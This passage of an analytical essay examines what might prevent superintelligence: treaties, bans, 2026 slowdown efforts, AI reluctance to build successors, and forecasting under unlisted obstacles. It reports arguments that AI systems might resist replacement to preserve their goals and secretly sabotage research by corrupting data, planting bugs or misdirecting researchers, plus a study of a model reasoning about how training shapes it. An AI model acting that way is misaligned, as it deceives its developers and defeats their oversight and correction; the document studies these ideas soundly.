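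*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, is one of the most detailed draft treaties. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the usual estimate for GPT-4 (2023). Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also forbids research that would make AI training much more efficient, since a developer could then reach superintelligence with too few chips for inspectors to notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

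Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simpler approach, in which the United States and China agree to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. This would be fairly easy to check, because large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. But it would leave the existing chips running, and Chan and colleagues estimate that these could already do the work of millions of researchers if AI reached expert level. The blog claims only that such a coarse agreement would provide "a significant delay".

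### How long would a ban last?

If a worldwide ban had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of other years, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three centuries. The table shows how these chances vary with the yearly risk.

| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 100 years | Survives 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
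| 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% |

For a ban on superintelligence to have an even chance of lasting 300 years, its risk of failing each year would have to be about 0.23 per cent, which is very low for an agreement among rival governments. Cappelen and colleagues suggest the treaties on chemical weapons as a model. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but its forces used sarin in 2017. The convention is still in force and most countries obey it, but a ban on superintelligence would fail the first time anyone built one.

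The yearly risk depends partly on how many countries could break the ban. If five countries could, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk is about 1 per cent. If twenty could, it is about 4 per cent, and the ban would more likely than not fail within 18 years.

More countries will be able to break the ban if AI gets cheaper to develop. Suppose the ban slows progress so much that the number of chips needed for a forbidden project halves only every five years. A project that needs 100,000 chips at first would need about 100 after fifty years. Inspectors who could easily find 100,000 chips might never notice 100. To keep the yearly risk low, governments would have to restrict research on algorithms and chips as well as large training runs, or keep lowering the limit on how many chips people may use without inspection. Either would make the ban more intrusive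 and probably less popular.

Other measures could make governments less eager to break the ban. If they shared the benefits of the AI systems that remained legal, each would have less to gain from cheating. Reliable inspection would also remove one motive to cheat, the fear that somebody else is already doing so. But a government could still leave the treaty openly, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

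If a ban lapsed, governments might restore it before anyone finished building superintelligence. Suppose the ban has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each year, governments have a 20 per cent chance of restoring it in each year of a lapse, and building superintelligence takes ten years of open research. Only about 11 per cent of lapses would last long enough, and the chance of getting through 300 years without superintelligence rises from 5 per cent to roughly 75 per cent. This assumes that research starts from nothing in every lapse. If researchers kept what they had learned in earlier lapses, a few short ones could together give them enough time to finish.

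Many supporters of a ban, including those who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, want it to last only until the work is safe and has public support, not for centuries.

### Efforts at prevention in 2026

By early December 2026, no major government had banned the development of superintelligence. AI companies had themselves asked governments for help slowing down. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause development together, as Quartz (2026) reported. The pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. In July, Fortune reported, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's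 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the laboratories believed none of them could risk slowing down alone.

Competition law may make it harder for AI companies to slow down together. After the heads of four companies endorsed a slowdown on 12 September, four paying subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object if each company decides on its own to slow down. Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks about a slowdown, or at least enabled them.

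Other plaintiffs want the courts to stop development. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models the week before (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

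The November lawsuit targets the process that Chalmers describes. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the allegedly unlawful practices. No court had ruled on the case when the site reported it a day later. A victory would bind several of the world's leading developers at once, but not Chinese companies, and the defendants could appeal or ask Congress to change the law. It would therefore be much more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it.

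According to Swenson, President Trump opposes a coordinated slowdown and has encouraged the companies to police themselves, but is open to more safeguards. Congress may regulate AI once the Democrats take control. The Chinese government has promised faster legislation and safety standards for AI. In November, the Communist Party's journal Qiushi warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The warning accepts much of Good's reasoning but does not include an offer to stop developing AI.

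International efforts have not gone much further. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Even if every signatory keeps its promises, the Paris Call won't stop anyone from building AI+.

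### How belief in the argument affects the outcome

Some of these efforts exist because people believe something like the singularity argument. In its June proposal, Anthropic argued for a pause mechanism partly on the grounds that AI systems may soon be able to design their own successors. A forecast can be self-defeating if people believe it and act on it. If engineers warn that a dam will burst, the owners may repair it, and the dam then holds. Similarly, if enough governments believed that superintelligence was coming and feared it, they might prevent it.

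Chalmers's "absent defeaters" clause covers this case, but anyone who forecasts superintelligence without it has to account for how people will react to the forecast.

But the same belief also gives governments a motive to race, as the discussion at West Point shows. Which motive is stronger depends largely on whether they expect the winner to control what it builds. Suppose two countries can each build AI+ or hold back, and the first to build it keeps control with probability q. Controlled AI+ is worth +10 to the country that built it and −10 to its rival. AI+ that nobody controls is worth −10 to both. If both countries build, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

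| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 20q − 10 | 10q − 10 |

Building is better for any q above zero if the rival builds, which is the West Point argument, but only for q above one half if the rival holds back. So governments that are confident of keeping control will each want to build whatever the other does, and a ban has to penalize cheating enough to deter it. Governments that expect to lose control would both prefer to stop if each could be sure the other had stopped, so good inspection might be enough. The example leaves out that racing may itself make loss of control more likely, which would be another reason to hold back.

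Evidence that AI is hard to control should make a ban easier to agree on, while progress in making it safe could revive the race to build it. Believing that superintelligence is possible doesn't by itself favour either a ban or a race. A race lasting a decade or two might be enough to produce superintelligence, but the desire to prevent it would have to survive every change of government until Chalmers's deadline.

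## Might AI systems decline to build their successors?

People build only the first systems in Chalmers's series. After that, each AI+ has to build the next. If one declines, the series ends there unless someone else takes over, and people might not know how to build the next system.

Chalmers thinks an AI+ might be unwilling to build its successor, either by design or out of self-interest. He adds that AI+ systems may be able to stop others from making further progress.

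### Reluctance by design

As a safety measure, developers might make AI systems reluctant to build successors. In what Chalmers calls a "cautious intelligence explosion", the first AI and AI+ systems have a strong aversion to creating further systems. People study them carefully and then decide whether to build the next generation, which has the same aversion at first.

How much this delays superintelligence depends on the number of generations. If people spent ten years studying each one, seven doublings of intelligence would add 70 years, but 49 gains of 10 per cent would add 490, past Chalmers's deadline.

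Chalmers says the method is very far from foolproof. Competition may lead developers to leave the aversion out, and even a reluctant system might rush to build a powerful successor in an emergency. The aversion also lasts only as long as the people who can retrain the system want to keep it, so it depends on human motives as much as a voluntary halt would.

### Salib's argument

The law professor Peter Salib develops Chalmers's other reason. Many writers assume that an AI system able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people and applies it to an AI system that is considering building a better one. When he writes of such a system's fears and reasons, he means only that it behaves as if it had them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

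1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, so a successor won't necessarily share its creator's goals.
2. Whatever its goals, a system has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A successor with different goals would therefore be a rival to its creator, and a stronger one.
3. Giving a more capable system the right goals is about as hard for AI as it is for people.
4. So a system that understands the danger and can't ensure that its successor shares its goals has good reason not to build one.

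The third step is the least obvious, because an AI system could give its successor the same objective function, the formula that developers use to score its behaviour in training. But if that formula rewards a system for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor would get credit only for its own, and the two would compete for steel.

They could avoid this by sharing a single score, but a trained system may not care about its score. Salib describes an AI system that learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world. It earned rewards only for opening chests, but keys were always scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. In the same way, a paper-clip maker might come to value bending metal, and its successor casting it. The successor would make more paper clips,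 but its creator would regard it as a failure. The creator also couldn't copy its real goals into its successor, because they would be spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. It would face the same risk if it retrained itself instead of building a separate system.

Salib expects AI systems to become able first to recognise this danger, then to improve themselves, and only later to control a successor's goals. He notes that most people can understand the danger, but few can advance AI research and nobody has solved the control problem. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". The rapid progress since then doesn't refute him, because people have been making the decisions. On Lawfare's podcast he claimed more modestly that, if systems recognise the danger first, the risk of runaway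 self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than the usual account implies.

### Would the reluctance last?

Salib predicts a pause that ends when the system learns how to pass on its goals. To defeat Chalmers's forecast, that problem would have to remain unsolved for centuries, even with AI+ systems working on it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI system produced by today's methods might work out how to build a much more comprehensible kind of AI. The system would still have to discover its own goals before it could pass them on, but unlike human researchers, it could experiment on copies of itself.

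An AI+ might also build a successor without a guarantee that the successor will share its goals. Suppose it can achieve 1 unit of whatever it values by carrying on as it is, 10 units by building a successor that shares its goals, and nothing if the successor doesn't share them. If it maximises the expected total, it will build whenever the chance of shared goals is above 10 per cent. If the successor could achieve 100 units, a chance above 1 per cent would be enough. A more cautious system would want a higher chance, and a large jump in ability might make shared goals less likely. But people continue to build AI although many of them think it could be catastrophic, so recognising a danger doesn't always stop people from going ahead.

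Alternatively, AI+ systems might not care whether they survive. Salib can answer that survival is useful for achieving other goals. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. An AI system that wanted to cure a disease might welcome being replaced by one that could cure it sooner. Salib accepts in a footnote that a system might welcome a replacement that fully shared its priorities.

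His argument therefore depends less on survival than on whether systems try to preserve their goals. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an everyday reason to expect this, since few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if it would also make them want to kill their loved ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational in the pursuit of its goals, because it no longer has the abandoned goal to fail at. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rational agents would be biased towards preserving their desires even if those desires were chosen at random. Both could be right, since a bias allows exceptions. One system that did not preserve its goals might be enough to continue the series.

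A cautious system could also improve itself in small steps and check its goals after each one. This might not protect the original goals, because each version would judge the next by its own standards. The twentieth version might approve of the twenty-first even though the first would have strongly objected to it. A first system that foresaw this might refuse to start, but one that didn't would begin a series in which no later system saw a reason to stop.

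Some improvements may hardly affect a system's goals. Salib admits that running on faster hardware is relatively safe, though he thinks a much faster mind might develop new priorities. He is more worried about copies, because a system that wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself would create rivals by copying itself. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. But in his 2012 reply he imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and says the gap between it and us would be at least as large as the gap between humans and dogs. So even systems that refused every riskier change might get close to AI++.

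### Orders and competition

Developers who use an AI system to design its successor need it to do the work, but it doesn't have to want the result. Salib's argument is about systems that improve themselves to achieve their own goals. He says in a footnote that people might also improve AI by using narrow systems that aren't aware of having goals, and he calls this a serious danger. If a more self-aware system refused to help, its developers could retrain it or use another one. Over time they would tend to keep the systems that cooperated.

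A reluctant system would then have to resist secretly. Salib suggests that AI systems could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code or steer them toward approaches that don't work. The systems would have an extra motive, since people usually stop running a model once they have a better one. But to prevent superintelligence, the sabotage would have to work in every capable laboratory for as long as people kept trying to build it.

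Competition among AI systems could also overcome their reluctance to build successors. Salib thinks they might cooperate better than people do, because there would be very few of them at first, they could show one another their code, and identical copies could predict one another's choices. He concedes that people would probably keep making more AI systems, and that their cooperation might then break down.

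A system that would otherwise decline to build a successor might build one if it expects to be replaced. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that people will replace the AI+ with a system that doesn't share its goals, unless it builds its own successor first. Carrying on without building one is then worth 0.1 units on average. A successor that shares the AI+'s goals is worth 10 units, so building one is the better choice if the chance of shared goals is above 1 per cent, rather than above 10 per cent as before.

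### When one willing system is enough

A believer in the singularity might reply that a single AI+ system that greatly values creating greater AI+ would make a singularity inevitable. Chalmers thinks this may well be right, but only if that system comes first, since existing AI+ systems could restrain a later one.

"Inevitable" seems too strong even if an enthusiastic system comes first, since it would still need chips, could meet with a disaster, and would need successors that shared its enthusiasm. Chalmers's limit is important because it means that reluctant systems must do more than refrain from building successors themselves. Suppose ten AI+ systems appear one after another, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to build a successor. If the reluctant ones merely refrain, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent, as it was for ten groups of people.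 If a reluctant first system would stop all the others, the chance falls to 10 per cent, because a successor appears only if the first system is willing.

A lead of a few weeks probably wouldn't be enough for the first AI+ to stop every rival. It would have to detect other projects, have some power over them, and want to use that power. The systems Salib describes might well want to, since a rival's successor would threaten them as much as their own would.

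### The AI Nanny

People could also build a system to hold back further AI. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) proposes one that would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, and it would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

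The Nanny would be an AI+, so building it would confirm that people could get that far, but the Nanny would then block the step to AI++. Goertzel's original design only delays superintelligence. If people switched it on in 2050, it would hand over control by 2250, which could still fall within the centuries Chalmers allows. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents the idea as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters could arise, and also considers a Nanny that would prevent a singularity forever.

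Chalmers objects that a Nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. He expects that by the time somebody had built a Nanny at one level, an ordinary system would exist at the next level, making the Nanny obsolete. If AI advanced one level a year and making a system into a Nanny took two extra years, the Nanny's builders would need a lead of more than two years over everyone else. Chalmers suggests that an enormous worldwide project might get that lead, but a single rogue project could get ahead of it.

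Goertzel had already considered how the Nanny would notice somebody building a system smarter than itself. He compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That is a reasonable answer if the Nanny is already in charge and only people are trying to outdo it, but it doesn't address Chalmers's worry that the smarter system will exist before the Nanny is ready.

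The Nanny's own goals are another difficulty. *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be easier, because it wouldn't have to preserve its goals through radical self-improvement. He is probably right, but its goals would still have to be good enough to leave it in charge of the world for two centuries. He also admits that either someone would have to impose the Nanny without permission or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. If they could cooperate that well, they might be able to enforce a ban without a Nanny.

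### What AI systems do in 2026

AI systems already help to build their successors, but mostly at human direction. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, feedback loops in which models help to improve models are "ramp[ing] up" inside the laboratories. For example, AI agents turned real-world work into the practice tasks used to train GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. Systems can do such work just by following instructions, so it reveals little about whether they would build successors if they could choose.

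Some evidence suggests that models consider how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training or future models. For example, it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers didn't want. Their best guess is that the habit came from the model's elaborate reasoning during training about how to earn rewards.

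This gives Salib's argument a little support, since a system must understand that later models can differ from it before it can fear their goals. But GLM-5.3 considered how to influence later models through its own behaviour, which is different from refusing to help build them. A system that expects to shape its successor may be more willing to build one. Also, most training updates make small changes to an existing model, whereas Salib is concerned with a much more capable successor.

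Asking models whether they would build a successor wouldn't reliably show whether they would, because they may give whatever answers they expect to score well. OpenAI found that some models' reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A more informative experiment would give a model real work on its successor, vary whether the successor is likely to share its goals, and compare how well the model does the work. Worse performance when the goals were likely to differ would be some evidence of reluctance. But AI+ systems might have quite different motives from the models that researchers can test now.

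## How should a forecast allow for obstacles nobody has listed?

A forecaster who estimates the chance of each defeater discussed so far still leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Chalmers's open-ended definition covers those too, but it gives no way to estimate how likely they are.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of probability call "anything else" a catch-all hypothesis. A doctor might consider three diseases and add "some other cause" to complete the list. If researchers then discover a new disease, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, that disease becomes a hypothesis of its own.

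In Bayesian reasoning, people give each hypothesis a probability, then raise or lower it according to how strongly the hypothesis predicted the evidence. The probabilities must sum to one, so the hypotheses have to cover every possibility. A catch-all hypothesis, "something else", ensures that they do, but nobody can say how strongly it predicted the evidence.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of containing it if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she first thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now consider carelessness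 over three million times as likely as care. But the result was very unlikely under either hypothesis, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

Suppose that she had set aside 1 per cent for "something else" before she started. What that 1 per cent should become depends on how likely five positive tests are if something else is going on:

| Chance of five positives under "something else" | New probability of "something else" |
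|---|---|
| Certain | 98% |
| 1 in 32 | 66% |
| 1 in a million | Less than 0.01% |

Contaminated strips would put her in the first row, but she can't know that until she has thought of contaminated strips.

Forecasters of AI can't easily tell how much to infer from the lack of any lasting obstacle since 2010. It is good evidence against unlisted obstacles that would have appeared early, but no evidence against those that would arise only once machines are more intelligent than people.

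The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 including a catch-all without giving it a number. The inspector could still say that carelessness is three million times as likely as care, but not how likely carelessness is. Likewise, a forecaster could say that a lasting ban is twice as likely as a sufficiently destructive war, but not how likely superintelligence is. This avoids false precision, but it is little help to a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for superintelligence.

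### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that catch-alls deserve to be taken seriously even in well-tested sciences. As *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains, scientists often accept a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is safe only if they have thought of all the plausible ones. Stanford thinks that in fundamental science they very probably have not, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors accepted, even though the evidence they had supported those theories equally well.

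Some people also forecast superintelligence by elimination, reasoning that it will arrive if no war, shortage, ban or loss of interest stops it. Suppose someone in 1710 had listed what might halt technological progress over the next three centuries. They could not have thought of nuclear war, an accident with self-replicating machines or a disaster caused by AI, all of which are among Chalmers's examples. They could have listed "war", but they would have given it far too low a probability, because no war fought with muskets could have destroyed industry everywhere.

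In reply to Stanford, Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the risk of having missed a rival theory depends on social and historical facts, such as how the scientific community is organised and how long ago the theory appeared. If many capable people have searched for a long time and found nothing, there is probably less to find.

By this standard, Chalmers's list does fairly well. Critics have had since 2010 to find gaps in it, and most of their proposals fit his headings. Prinz's simulators would cause a catastrophe, and Salib's reluctant AI systems are a case of disinclination. But none of these critics has been able to observe an AI+, and people are least likely to think of obstacles that arise only among systems more intelligent than they are.

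### Reserving probability for new hypotheses

Wenmackers and Romeijn develop Shimony's idea in two ways. In the "silent" version, a forecaster states all probabilities on the supposition that the list is complete. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has an unspecified probability τ, and the forecaster multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − τ.

For example, suppose a forecaster who ignores unlisted obstacles gives superintelligence a 60 per cent chance of arriving within the period, a ban a 25 per cent chance of preventing it and a war a 15 per cent chance. If she sets τ, the reserve for unlisted obstacles, at 10 per cent, these figures fall to 54, 22.5 and 13.5 per cent. Later, somebody points out that companies might block one another with patents. If she gives this obstacle 4 per cent, she takes that from the reserve, which falls to 6 per cent, and leaves the other figures alone.

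Economists call the rule that the old ratios stay the same "reverse Bayesianism", which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) traces to Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. The paper also describes setting aside an event for "that which is not yet understood" and dividing it up with each discovery. It adds that people's beliefs after a discovery may reflect ordinary evidence as well as the new possibility. For instance, if companies actually failed to agree about patents, that might be a sign that governments would fail to agree on a ban. The forecaster should then lower her figure for a ban relative to the one for a war.

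John Earman, one of the critics of hedged laws discussed earlier, objected that each draw on a reserve leaves less for later ideas. If each new obstacle took half of what remained of a 10 per cent reserve, the first would get 5 per cent and the fifth only 0.3 per cent, but an obstacle isn't less dangerous because people thought of it late. Wenmackers and Romeijn believe their version escapes this objection, but it leaves the size of the catch-all open, and a forecaster who needs a number has to choose one. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) found that their method also loses the usual guarantee that someone who keeps collecting evidence will eventually settle on the true hypothesis. The paper offers a repaired version, but guarantees about the long run matter little for an event that can happen only once.

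These rules apply once somebody has thought of a new obstacle. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that updating can't produce the idea. Updating also doesn't settle how large the reserve should have been. That has to be estimated some other way, perhaps from how often people have met surprises before. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models people who assign a probability that the next object they sample will be of a kind they have never seen.

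In 1953 Good himself published a simple way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind, based partly on an idea of Turing's. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Suppose historians studied 50 abandoned technologies and found six that were each abandoned for a reason that applied to none of the others. The chance that the next abandoned technology would have a new reason would be about 6/50, or 12 per cent. Nobody has compiled such a list, and superintelligence may differ too much from past technologies for the figure to carry over, but it would at least be a starting point based on evidence.

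### Why a car won't start

People also overlook causes they already know about. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in an experiment published in *Fault Trees* (1978). They gave college students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason caused. One group saw the full diagram, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

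Students who saw a shortened diagram should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The table gives the results from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), which also covers a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics. The last column shows the total that people who saw the full diagram assigned to "other" and to the branches missing from the shortened diagram.

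| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | "Other", if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16 per cent of the missing share into "other" in the first case and 28 per cent in the second, and gave the rest to the causes still listed. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 per cent, though there were only 29 of them.

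In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This is more worrying for a forecaster, because a short list of defeaters could lower the estimate of the total risk as well as the estimate for "anything else". People also gave a branch more importance when the researchers split it in two, so a forecaster who divides "prevention" into treaties, court orders and sabotage may end up with a higher total than one who leaves it whole.

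Later researchers asked why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- The missing causes don't come to mind.
- People are unsure which category a cause belongs to.
- People trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes.

They found good evidence for the first explanation and some for the second, but none for the third. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

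The experiments test whether people's answers are consistent, not whether 7.8 per cent is the right figure for "other". The researchers also removed large branches on purpose, whereas someone carefully making their own list would be unlikely to forget the ignition. So it would be a mistake to apply the car study's percentages to AI. But if people neglect causes they would recognise at once, they are unlikely to allow enough for causes nobody has thought of.

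### Do projects overrun or fail?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when similar projects have overrun. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56. When asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students gave an average estimate of 49 days, which was still too short.

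Kahneman and Tversky proposed estimating how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, instead of by imagining its steps. A student who knows that earlier students took 1.6 times as long as they expected can allow for illness, lost data and a slow supervisor without guessing which of them will occur. This is probably the best way to allow for unlisted obstacles when there are enough similar projects to learn from.

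An overrun on that scale would hardly matter for Chalmers's forecast. If researchers expected superintelligence in 60 years and it took 1.6 times as long, it would arrive in 96 years. It would miss a 300-year deadline only if it took more than five times as long as they expected. Buehler and his co-authors also found that people don't underestimate how long others will take, so the planning fallacy is a better reason to distrust AI developers' own schedules than to distrust outside forecasts.

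### Is the list of survival stories complete?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk from AI by listing ways humanity could survive it. Besides the technical and cultural plateaus, they include "alignment", in which powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, and "oversight", in which people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity. They calculate the probability that AI destroys humanity by multiplying together the chances that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

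The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the list may leave out ways to survive, which would make the result only an upper bound on the risk. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them hostile to human goals, where none can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. This scenario doesn't fit comfortably under any of the four headings.

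Dung says that adding a fifth story called "all the others" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. Broadening the existing headings doesn't help either, because a scenario affects the estimate only if the forecaster thought about it. The same applies to Chalmers's headings, as the musket example shows. But leaving the fifth story out has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, which is surely too low. Grossi (2025) similarly argues in *What are the odds?* that uncertainty about which states of the world are possible affects any estimate from this model.

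Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound in principle, and they are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. But they doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. It would be fairly unusual for him to stay away for some other reason, so your estimate should be about right.

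The size of the overestimate depends on the chance that humanity survives in some unlisted way if all the listed stories fail. Suppose that each of the four stories has a 50 per cent chance of failing. The estimated risk is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If humanity would survive in some unlisted way in a fifth of those cases, the true risk is 5 per cent. If it would survive in four fifths of them, the true risk is just over 1 per cent. The party example is meant to show that the chance of surviving in an unlisted way is small.

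But a host knows why people miss parties because many guests have missed them before and usually explained why. The host could even count how many of the last 50 absences had a reason that wasn't on the list, whereas nobody can do this for civilisations that have built superhuman AI. Even mechanics, who see a great many cars that won't start, allowed for less than half of what was missing from the diagram. One round of commentary was also enough to find a story that Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add. Their list has another gap if it is used to forecast whether extremely powerful AI will arrive at all. A war that ended computer research but left survivors is neither a scientific barrier nor a ban, although they chose to set other threats aside.

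Dung's solution is to use two lists, either of which may be incomplete. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, and a list of ways AI could destroy humanity gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, there must be a mistake. A forecaster could do the same for superintelligence, using a list of defeaters and structural obstacles for the upper bound and a list of routes to AI++ for the lower bound. But these bounds hold only if the estimates for the listed items are right. Someone who thinks a lasting ban is twice as likely as it is could put the upper bound for superintelligence below its true probability.

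### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Many past forecasts about AI can now be checked, and several were wrong. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. According to Chalmers, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 article that a singularity would occur by 2021, partly by extrapolating trends in computer hardware. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and no longer endorses the estimate.

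These predictions failed mainly because the forecasters underestimated the difficulty of the problem, not because of a war, treaty or loss of interest. Funding fell at times, but mostly because the research had disappointed. In 2010, Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck had been software, not hardware. The difficulty of the problem isn't a defeater, and so far it has caused only delay. The failed predictions are therefore a good reason to distrust short timetables, but a weaker reason to expect that superintelligence won't arrive for centuries.

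More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The superforecasters who estimated the risk of nuclear catastrophe in the 2022 tournament also gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and by late 2026 AI systems were solving research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

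AI researchers have changed their minds quickly too. In 2022, those surveyed by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047.

Forecasters would do better to widen their range of dates in both directions, because no simple correction would have worked in every period. For example, adding several decades to the enthusiasts' dates would have improved forecasts made in 1965 but worsened those made in 2022.

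### Unlisted accelerants

If people can overlook obstacles, they can also overlook things that speed up progress. Companies developed graphics processors largely for video games, for example, but the chips turned out to be well suited to training neural networks. In 2012 researchers used two of them to train a network that easily won a leading image-recognition contest. Someone who allows only for unlisted obstacles will therefore tend to expect superintelligence too late.

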